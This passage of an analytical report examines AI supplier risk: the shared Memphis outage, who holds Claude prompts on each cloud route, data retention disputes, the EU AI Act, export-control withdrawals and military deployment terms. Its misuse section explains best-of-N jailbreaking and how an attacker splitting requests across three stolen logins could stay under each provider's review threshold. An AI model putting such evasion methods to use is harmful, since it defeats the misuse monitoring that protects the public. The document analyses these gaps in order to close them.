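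This would suggest that Claude and Grok ran in different buildings, but Anthropic may have had machines on the same campus as Grok. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes Anthropic's capacity as "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", at $1.25 billion a month and with 90 days' notice on either side.

### What the companies confirmed

SpaceXAI reported "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) adds that Musk promised corrective action but the company did not disclose the cause. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for an affected partner, though there may be others. By October SpaceX was also earning money from compute contracts with Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, according to Khaleej Times'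 *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without saying whose infrastructure it was, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Neither company mentioned an outside source in its comments to WIRED. SpaceXAI has confirmed that the Memphis outage took Grok down, but no company has publicly confirmed that it took Claude down.

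None of the three appears to have published a detailed root-cause report, and International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* noted that none had done so by the next day. OpenAI does publish such reports after some failures. OpenAI (2026) explained that on 4 March an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued infrastructure changes at once, cutting the capacity available to its models for about half an hour. OpenAI also published a root cause for a failure on 2 June. A similar page from Anthropic would probably settle whether Claude's trouble began in Memphis.

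### A common site for Grok and Claude

The timing is the best evidence that the Claude and Grok outages had a common site. Their errors began seven minutes apart, and Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing, but ITPro found that none of their clouds had reported downtime. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, told ITPro that its services were normal.

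The pattern of failure could also fit the loss of one site out of several. Anthropic listed certain Mythos, Fable and Opus models as affected but not Sonnet 5, which had failed in an August incident. A software fault in the listed models could look the same, however. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that users received "Overloaded" errors, which would also fit a loss of capacity. But this detail comes from a machine-written summary, and ordinary heavy demand can produce the same error.

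What failed is less clear. Colossus 1 draws on the public grid. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that Colossus 2 joined that grid only around 1 December. Before then it appears to have run on gas turbines. A grid fault could have stopped Colossus 1, but it would not have directly stopped Grok if Grok was running at Colossus 2. A fault at Colossus 2, or in a network or control system that serves several campuses, could have hit Grok and Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 together.

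The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies the region's electricity, recorded its highest demand of the year on 3 September, during a heatwave with temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit (TVA, 2026). But Grok failed at 8:30 in the morning in Memphis, well before the hottest part of the day, and a TVA spokesperson said that the authority did not expect to cut anyone's supply (NewsChannel 5, *TVA says it's prepared for continued heat wave*, 2026). The heat might have strained cooling equipment, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

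### Users moving to ChatGPT

ITPro also reports a theory from users on X that ChatGPT may have failed because so many people switched to it when Claude and Grok went down. If so, OpenAI would depend on the Memphis data centre even though it rents nothing there.

The order of events is consistent with this theory, since ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. However, OpenAI's explanation suggests a different cause. A routing error normally means that a system sent requests to the wrong place, and OpenAI did not mention unusual demand. If OpenAI did fix the error by 8:17, ChatGPT recovered while Grok was still down and several Claude models were failing, so the extra demand should still have been present. The second period of errors that Xinhua describes would fit the theory better.

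Complaint counts don't help much, because they depend heavily on how many people use the service and the tracking site. Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of faults, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its highest total for the service in over a year. Pulsetic's count for the same incident peaked at 11 an hour. OpenAI could test the theory by comparing the number of requests it received at 7:30 with a normal Thursday, but it has not published those numbers.

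### How unlikely was a coincidence?

If each of the three services were impaired in 2% of hours, independently of the others, the chance of all three being impaired in a given hour would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.000008. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the expected overlap would be about 0.07 hours, or about one hour every 14 years.

The 2% is a reasonable assumption for Claude. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the service through which programmers use Claude was available 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, so it was impaired for about 1%. The summer was worse, with Pulsetic and IsDown recording at least seven Claude incidents between 29 July and 24 August. The shortest lasted 28 minutes, on 20 August (IsDown), and the longest just over seven hours, on 5 August (Pulsetic). Together they lasted about 20 hours, or a little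 over 2% of the time from 29 July to 2 September. Most were partial failures, but status pages can understate how long incidents last. For example, Pulsetic's record for 14 August shows a notice that was open for 30 minutes and errors that lasted more than four hours.

The figure of one hour in 14 years is much weaker evidence for a single cause than it seems, because companies that share no supplier can still tend to fail at the same times.

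- **Working hours.** Demand rises when American offices open. AI Central, in *AI and Outage Risks*, quotes a programmer who complained in 2025 that Claude began to fail "the moment US working hours start". This is an anecdote, and some incidents do happen at night. The one on 24 August began at 9:50 in the evening Pacific time on the 23rd, according to Pulsetic, while the one on 13 August came on a weekday morning, according to Pulsetic.
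- **Updates.** Engineers also tend to change software during the working day, and changes cause failures, as OpenAI's did in March. Several companies might install the same urgent security fix on the same morning.
- **Load that moves between services.** If users of a failed chatbot switch to another, the second becomes more likely to fail.

These effects change the result a good deal. The figures below use the same 2% average for each service.

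| Assumption | Expected overlap of all three | One hour of overlap every |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent and spread evenly | 0.07 hours a year | 14 years |
| 60% of each service's impaired time falls in the same 50 working hours a week | 0.18 hours a year | 5.5 years |
| All of it falls in those 50 hours | 0.79 hours a year | 15 months |
| Failures are spread evenly, but ChatGPT is impaired 20% of the time when the other two are down | 0.70 hours a year | 17 months |

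People also do this calculation only after a striking set of outages. Five comparable AI services make ten possible groups of three, so even if they failed independently, some three of them would be down at the same time for about 0.7 hours a year.

The seven-minute gap between Claude's failure and Grok's is more informative. If a typical outage lasts three hours, 2% downtime is about 58 outages a year. The chance that an unrelated Grok outage starts within seven minutes before or after a given Claude outage is then about 1 in 640. Such a coincidence would happen about once in 11 years, or once in eight if 60% of the outages fall in working hours. Together with SpaceX's apology to its compute partners, this makes a common cause in Memphis by far the most likely explanation for these two outages.

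The ChatGPT outage can be explained without a shared cause. Claude and Grok were down together for 2 hours 46 minutes. On the same assumptions, the chance that an unrelated three-hour ChatGPT outage would overlap that period is about 4%, or 8% during working hours. These figures may be too low for that week. Pingoru's *ChatGPT Work Mode High Error Rates* (2026) records another ChatGPT incident on the evening of 2 September, Pacific time, and Pingoru's *Users in APAC region may face increased error in ChatGPT* (2026) records a third just after midnight on the 4th. With three incidents in about 31 hours, it is not very surprising that one fell on the morning of the Memphis outage. The public evidence fits a common cause for Grok and Claude and a separate fault at OpenAI better than one cause for all three.

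### Assessing a data centre that someone else runs

A compute customer such as Anthropic can monitor its own machines, so it knows within seconds if thousands of chips stop responding. This may be how Anthropic identified the cause in 15 minutes. But the customer does not automatically learn why the chips stopped, or whether the landlord's other buildings are having problems.

An assessor can learn some of this from public records before a contract is signed. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (2025) reported that Colossus 1 had 150 megawatts from the grid and 150 megawatts of batteries as backup, with another 150 megawatts from the grid due that autumn. Unless SpaceX has added batteries since, the batteries could supply only about half of the 300 megawatts that Anthropic rented. The report does not include how many minutes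 they last at full load, which an assessor would also want to know.

Colossus 2 also faced a legal risk to its power supply. In February environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 gas turbines that they said lacked permits. The company later obtained a permit for 41 turbines. Campaigners appealed, but Mississippi's regulators upheld the permit in November. A court order against the turbines could have cut the site's power just as a technical fault could, and an assessor who looked only at engineering would miss that risk.

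The remaining questions need answers from the landlord, and the time to secure them is before signing:

- Which power lines, cooling plant, network links and control software serve both the customer's machines and the landlord's own products?
- After a failure, whose machines does the landlord restart first?
- How quickly must the landlord report a fault, and does it owe a written root cause afterwards?
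- When did the backup power last carry the full load, and may the customer see the test record?

The question about restarting matters most when the landlord is a competitor. SpaceX had its own Grok users waiting as well as its tenants. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, so there is no sign that SpaceX put itself first, though Anthropic may have recovered by using computers elsewhere. Anthropic was short of capacity in May and may not have been able to insist on good terms. Its reliance on SpaceX has grown since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the two companies were still agreeing new or amended contracts in October.

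### Two AI suppliers with one landlord

For a business that buys both Claude and Grok so that one can back up the other, SpaceX is both a third party, as the direct supplier of Grok, and a fourth party, as a supplier to Anthropic. Separate files on Anthropic and SpaceX would not show that the backup may depend on the same campus as the main service. Cursor was in roughly this position, since it offers both models and, according to International Business Times Australia, blamed both for its problems that morning.

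In this case the customer could have found the overlap. Anthropic announced the lease in May, and SpaceX described it in a public prospectus two weeks later. Anyone who traced Claude and Grok to their data centres would have seen that both depended on SpaceX. Most leases get less publicity, and suppliers may refuse to list their sites for reasons of security or competition. They can more easily answer a narrower question, such as "If the Memphis sites went offline at nine on a weekday morning, what share of your requests for this model could you still serve?" A business can ask both suppliers this and compare their answers without learning where their other sites are.

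The answers may be out of date within months, because developers rent new capacity and move models around. A contract could require the supplier to give notice when more than, say, a quarter of the capacity behind a model moves to a single site. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that unless the cause of overlapping failures is clear, businesses cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely a repeat is. He recommends that they map their dependencies, including the infrastructure their AI providers rely on.

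Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a piece of work and checking that employees can finish it with the backup, without asking for new access or waiting for engineers. The events of 3 September are a reason to repeat the test with two suppliers missing. A small model that runs on the company's own computers might be enough for the most urgent tasks, even if it is clearly worse.

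### The value of spare capacity

Anthropic had seen earlier in the year how useful capacity elsewhere can be. On 26 and 27 March, a network fault in its infrastructure disrupted two of its models for nearly ten hours. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), it ended the disruption by moving the work to healthy infrastructure.

The spare capacity a developer needs depends on the size of its largest site. A developer with five equal data centres, whose peak demand uses 75% of total capacity, can lose one site and still serve everyone from the remaining 80%. If peak demand uses 95%, losing a site means it cannot serve about one request in six. Anthropic raised its customers' limits when it announced the Colossus lease, which suggests that it was using the new capacity to meet demand rather than holding it in reserve.

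Lost sales alone would rarely justify keeping a data centre idle in reserve. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $3.75 million an hour. At that rate, a complete failure from 6:23 to 9:16 would have interrupted about $11 million of sales, less than a hundredth of one month's rent to SpaceX. The real loss would probably be smaller, since subscribers pay by the month and some customers send their requests later. The stronger reasons for a reserve are that some customers would leave after repeated failures, and that a few hours without service could do real harm for customers such as hospitals.

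A developer can make the reserve cheaper by using it for training, which can pause for a few hours and resume. This works only if the models are already set up to run on the chips at the other site and the customer's data may go there. Axios notes that customers in regulated industries often need their data to stay in a particular country or region. A bank with that restriction cannot use spare computers on another continent, so it should ask how much reserve its supplier holds inside the region.

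## Claude sold through three clouds

Businesses can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through Amazon and Google. The model is the same however a business buys it, but the route determines who receives the *prompts*, the text and files that a customer sends to the model. It therefore also affects who could notice somebody misusing it.

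### Who holds the prompts on each route

Amazon and Google each sell Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Amazon runs Claude on its own infrastructure, which Anthropic's staff cannot access, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. On Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, the cloud business), Amazon checks the customer's identity and sends the bill, while Anthropic runs the model and handles the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Google Cloud offers one version that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages.

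Microsoft's service, Foundry, has two hosting options, and Anthropic operates both. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the most capable models, Fable and Mythos, only under the option that runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. A customer who buys Fable from Microsoft therefore sends its prompts to Anthropic.

The table compares the ways to buy Claude Fable on standard terms in autumn 2026. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic restricts, but has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The Amazon and Google columns cover the versions those companies manage, and the Amazon column covers Fable 5 and 5.1. Claude Platform on AWS works like buying directly from Anthropic.

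| Question | Direct from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts? | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
| For how long? | 30 days; longer if flagged | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 30 days; longer if flagged |
| Who looks for misuse? | Anthropic | Amazon | Google, with automated tools from both companies | Anthropic |
| Who can suspend an account? | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Anthropic; probably also Microsoft, which controls the Azure account |
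| What reaches Anthropic? | Prompts and answers | No prompts or answers | Prompts and answers, by Google's account | Prompts and answers, plus billing and contact details from Microsoft |

Google Cloud and Anthropic give different accounts of how they handle Fable 5 data on Google Cloud. Google Cloud tells customers they must let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, so that Anthropic can monitor for abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic examines the data there, or one page may be out of date. A customer that promises its own clients that no other company will see their files should get a written answer on whether Anthropic can see them before using Fable 5 through Google Cloud.

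When Fable 5 came out in June, customers had to allow Amazon to share their data with Anthropic. By November that setting was obsolete. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers now authorise Amazon's own staff to review their prompts, and Amazon sends none of those prompts to Anthropic. Anthropic still decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude models without their data being retained.

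Earlier models leave fewer records of their use. Amazon keeps no prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. Some customers who buy directly from Anthropic have *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic stores no prompts except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that sort text by the kind of harm it might involve.

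### Misuse spread across routes

Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to recognise from a single message.

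An attacker could avoid review by spreading requests across companies. For example, an attacker might have stolen logins from three businesses, one that buys Claude directly, one that buys it through Amazon Bedrock and one that buys it through Google. The attacker sends 120 variations of a request each day, 40 through each login. If reviewers look only at groups of more than 100 similar requests, Anthropic, Amazon and Google would each see 40 and do nothing, while a reviewer with all three logs would see 120 and examine them.

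Using Microsoft's Foundry would not help this attacker much, because Anthropic could combine those requests with the ones it receives directly. The main split is between Anthropic's logs and Amazon's. If Google does share Fable prompts with Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock is the only one of the four routes whose prompts Anthropic cannot see at all.

Suspensions have the same weakness. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when Amazon's systems find a likely violation, Amazon may email the customer to ask what it is doing, and may suspend the account if the customer does not comply or reply. The process described there does not include telling Anthropic who the customer was. A suspended customer could therefore apply for an account with Anthropic, and Anthropic might have no reason to refuse.

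No single company can measure how often this happens, because the evidence would be in separate logs. Even simple totals are hard to compile. Anthropic publishes the number of reports it makes about child sexual abuse material (14,825 in the first half of 2026) and says its detection covers its own services. Amazon may make its own reports about material it finds on Bedrock, so Anthropic's figure may not be the total for Claude.

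Amazon and Anthropic could warn each other without sharing prompts. Before Fable's release, an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed Amazon to share classifier metrics with the companies whose models it sold. A weekly count of suspected jailbreaks on Bedrock might show Anthropic that a new method was spreading. To connect the three logins in the example, though, the companies would also need to compare more specific data, such as the wording of the requests or the IP addresses they came from.

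### Why customers want the routes kept apart

Many customers chose a cloud because it kept their prompts away from the developer. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argues that Bedrock's whole value was being a neutral party between companies and model makers, and that without this neutrality, using Bedrock amounts to buying from Anthropic with fewer features.

Trade secrets are one reason. A drug company's questions about a molecule can reveal what it plans to develop, and a law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents. These customers worry about more than whether the developer will train on their data, which Anthropic says it never does without permission. A second copy of the prompts also gives thieves another place to steal them from, as the Mercor breach showed.

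The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on a customer's instructions, bring in another processor only with the customer's authorisation. If Amazon passes prompts to Anthropic, an insurer that uses Bedrock has one more company to approve and may have to tell its own clients. Foundry had no European data zone for Claude in July, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, barred Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason.

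These are good reasons for the companies not to share the text of prompts, but weaker reasons to withhold every warning. A warning that someone used a stolen login to try to hack with Claude need not include the victim's files. It might still count as personal data, so the companies would need a legal basis for sharing it and a limit on what each could do with it.

### The dispute over Fable's prompts

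Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days, however customers accessed the model. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its classifiers flagged a violation. Customers objected on social media, and some began looking for technical ways to refuse retention. InfoQ (2026) describes a rule that a company's administrators could use to stop all its teams from turning on retention in Bedrock.

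Anthropic had acknowledged in its own report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that its business might suffer if competitors did not adopt it, according to Metz's Bloomberg story *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In August OpenAI announced zero retention for its own customers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A month later Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and began releasing an early version on 23 November.

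Under the new arrangement, eligible business customers still keep prompts for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which examines the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds signs of an attack, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data, according to Metz.

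Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers wanted to do the reviewing themselves because their staff, unlike outsiders, already have clearance to read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important. Wells Fargo, for example, will keep its logs under its own control while Anthropic operates the detection.

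This probably solves most of the privacy problem. It is less useful against the attacker with three stolen logins, because a scan of one customer's storage covers only that customer. Anthropic could notice that several alerts arrived in the same week, but without the prompts it would struggle to tell whether they had the same source. Each customer could read its own prompts but would know nothing about the other two customers.

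There was also a gap before the new system was ready, because from September eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. Amazon's documentation extends this to 31 December. Banks are unlikely to attack anyone with Claude, but thieves want their logins, and Anthropic wrote that stolen enterprise logins are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. OpenAI is testing an arrangement that hides prompts from the developer even while the model processes them. If customers come to expect that, developers will have to find more of their evidence outside the prompts.

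### Partner platforms in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models. In April 2026, two months before the Fable rule took effect, Anthropic recorded that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The rule appears in a separate policy on what Anthropic calls covered models. Anthropic applies that policy on its own services and on all three clouds.

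The company also publishes Risk Reports every few months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that hacking was the biggest influence on the August report, including its account of the retention decision. Hacking is not one of the four threats for which Anthropic's policy requires a formal rating, so someone who read only the ratings would miss the main reason customers now have to keep their prompts.

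Anthropic also admits in the August report that it overlooked the systems outside contractors use to rate Claude's answers, leaving its bioweapon filters off there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 133 million conversations passed through these systems. The gap lasted eleven months, according to rud.is. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this caused real-world harm, partly because most of the conversations were short.

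Anthropic has corrected its February report, which it says "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk in February as low rather than very low, and it considers other problems of this kind more likely than before.

These were Anthropic's own feedback platforms, so the company could inspect them once it thought to look. It cannot do that on Bedrock, where it relies on Amazon to keep the filters running and review what they flag. This is like a SOC report that leaves out a subcontractor's controls. A Risk Report could list each sales route, name the company that checks for misuse there, and record when Anthropic last saw evidence that the checks worked. Amazon could provide that evidence without disclosing any customer's prompts by having its own staff send forbidden requests and sharing the results.

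### Information duties under the EU AI Act

European law makes some of these exchanges compulsory. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic, to give documentation to *downstream providers*, companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must let them understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use rules, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

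Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its transparency chapter commits them to publish a contact point and to answer a downstream provider's request for documentation within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A software firm that builds a claims assistant on Claude can therefore ask Anthropic for documentation even if it bought access to the model from Amazon.

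The Act requires much less information to go back to the developer. Article 55 obliges providers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. Under the Code's safety chapter, a provider must send its first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both periods start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so if the evidence is in Amazon's logs and Amazon does not pass it on, Anthropic's deadline may never start.

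The Code commits providers to making it easy for downstream companies, users and others to report incidents to them, but it does not oblige a cloud company that resells the model unchanged to send such reports. The Act's definition of a distributor covers sellers of AI systems and does not mention models, so it is unclear how far the distributor's duties apply to a cloud company that sells bare access to Claude.

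High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, carry stronger duties. Article 25 requires the maker of such a system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Article 26 requires those who use the system to monitor it and warn its maker of serious risks. These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The delay does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

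For the next year, a business in the EU has a right to get information about the model from its developer, but a cloud provider has no clear duty to tell the developer about misuse. Anthropic can partly address this by contract. Its agreement with Amazon could require Amazon to report any Claude customer it suspends for hacking, giving the customer's name and the type of violation but no prompts.

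### The withdrawal of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out. The order required Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The order was separate from the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

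The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. A narrower response must have been very hard because Anthropic knows little about who uses its models. It does not handle prompts on Bedrock at all, and even when it sells directly, it may know only that a company has an account, not which employees use it or what passports they hold. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

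Amazon withdrew the models too, at Anthropic's request. Both came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so the withdrawal lasted 19 days.

A business with contracts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft was well protected against ordinary faults. If each cloud were down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down at once for about four seconds a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 of the time). But the order made Fable unavailable through all three for 19 days. A fourth or fifth reseller would have made no difference, because all the contracts depended on one developer, which had to obey one government.

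For Fable, the three contracts offer less protection even against ordinary faults. The version sold through Microsoft Foundry runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so a failure there could stop both Foundry and direct access. Bedrock has its own capacity, so a customer that wants a second route for technical reasons gets more protection from adding Bedrock.

The customers who lost least in June were those who could move their work to another model. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available everywhere, and Virtualization Review's *As Fable/Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) describes how, by 30 June, Microsoft was promoting other Claude models to businesses while Fable and Mythos were still off. But customers had to arrange the switch themselves. Anthropic offers a setting that automatically sends a request to a second model when the first is unavailable, but it does not work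 on Bedrock or Foundry. Customers there have to write that step into their own software and test it in advance.

Teams that had treated the three-day-old model as a trial were also better off. A team that had turned on data sharing for one project to try Fable 5 had less to undo than one that had turned it on for its whole Amazon account. Account-wide permission stayed in place after the model disappeared, and InfoQ advised teams that had granted it to restore zero retention. Few businesses can have relied heavily on Fable by then, so the June withdrawal was a warning that caused fairly little disruption. The same order in November, after five months of use, would have interrupted much more work.

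Opus would not have helped if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. To prepare for that, a customer needs a model from another developer, and Bedrock and Google both sell OpenAI's models under the same account as Claude. OpenAI is also an American company subject to the same export controls, so a European hospital might also want a model it can download and run on its own computers. The hospital's risk register entry for Claude should name Anthropic and the US government as well as the cloud provider that bills it.

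## Two deployment partnerships: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Palantir

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable in June 2026 because the services running the model would switch it off at Anthropic's request. A developer loses that control when a partner holds its own copy of a model and decides when to use it. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to manage this risk through a joint board that reviewed models before release. Anthropic relied on contract terms when the US military began to use Claude through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.

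### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019. It supplied the computers OpenAI used to develop its models and built those models into its own products, such as the search engine Bing. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or its deployment in other products.

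The joint Deployment Safety Board did these reviews. Staff prepared files for the board showing which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The files could include outside evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board's processes dated from 2021, and by October 2023 it had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

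Microsoft then separately reviewed each finished product, because an application can add protections that the model alone lacks. In Bing Chat, for example, Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in a session to keep long conversations from drifting.

This suited the usual split in knowledge between a model's developer and the company that deploys it. But Microsoft's description of the board names no members and gives no rule for resolving disagreements between the two sides, so it is hard to tell whether the board could block a release or only advise against one.

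### The reported test in India

The board already existed when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without its approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Microsoft tested the model through Bing in India in 2022, without users' knowledge and against OpenAI's advice.

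Windows Central's article on the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adds that he did not share the information about the test. It also says that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in the report the article was summarising. If OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman, OpenAI's seat on a joint board did not guarantee that they would learn of a breach.

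Microsoft's 2023 statement lists GPT-4 among the models the joint board had reviewed. This is consistent with the New Yorker's account, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the model's public launch in March 2023. A review then would have protected later users but not the people in India.

Microsoft may also have thought that a small trial did not count as a release. A test on real search users looks like a deployment by most definitions, but unless the companies had defined "deployment" in writing, each could apply its own definition. The more basic weakness was that the board could review only what somebody brought to it. Microsoft ran the computers and the search engine, so it probably needed nothing further from OpenAI to start the test.

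### Release decisions after 2023

By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft each described their own release checks. OpenAI (2025) lists a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, which oversees major releases. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on how the company decides whether to release AI models and systems. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* also provides for testing its most advanced models for early signs of high-risk abilities.

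These internal checks could work alongside a joint board or replace it, so they do not show whether the board survived the new agreements that the two companies made in 2025 and 2026. If it did, it would cover less than it used to, because Amazon and Google now sell OpenAI's models too. A board of OpenAI and Microsoft members would have no say over a trial that Amazon ran on its own customers.

### Claude on military networks

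US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Much of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from a lawsuit, particularly the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Lin refers to "platform partners" and a prime contractor without naming Palantir.

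These partners accepted a usage policy that was looser than Anthropic's commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had handed the model to the Department or its prime contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. Amazon looks for misuse by its customers on Amazon Bedrock, but on the military's systems only the Department and its contractors could check whether the Department was keeping to the terms.

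The Department had much better information about the model than Anthropic had about how the Department used it. Before approving each new version, the Department and outside cloud providers tested it on prompts that resembled real work. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. The Department had also spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

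### The January operation and the February deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

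A military operation then worsened the disagreement. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, later wrote that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that their terms clearly permitted.

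Michael's evidence was narrower than this suggests. In a declaration to the court, he traced the complaint to one unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, reportedly Palantir. The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, had a legal or moral concern, or meant something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

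Each party probably knew only part of this episode. The executive knew why he or she had asked, the vendor knew how the question was worded, and the Department knew what Claude had done in the operation. A short written question from Anthropic to the Department, through a channel agreed in advance, would have left less room for the suspicion that followed.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

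### The orders of 27 February

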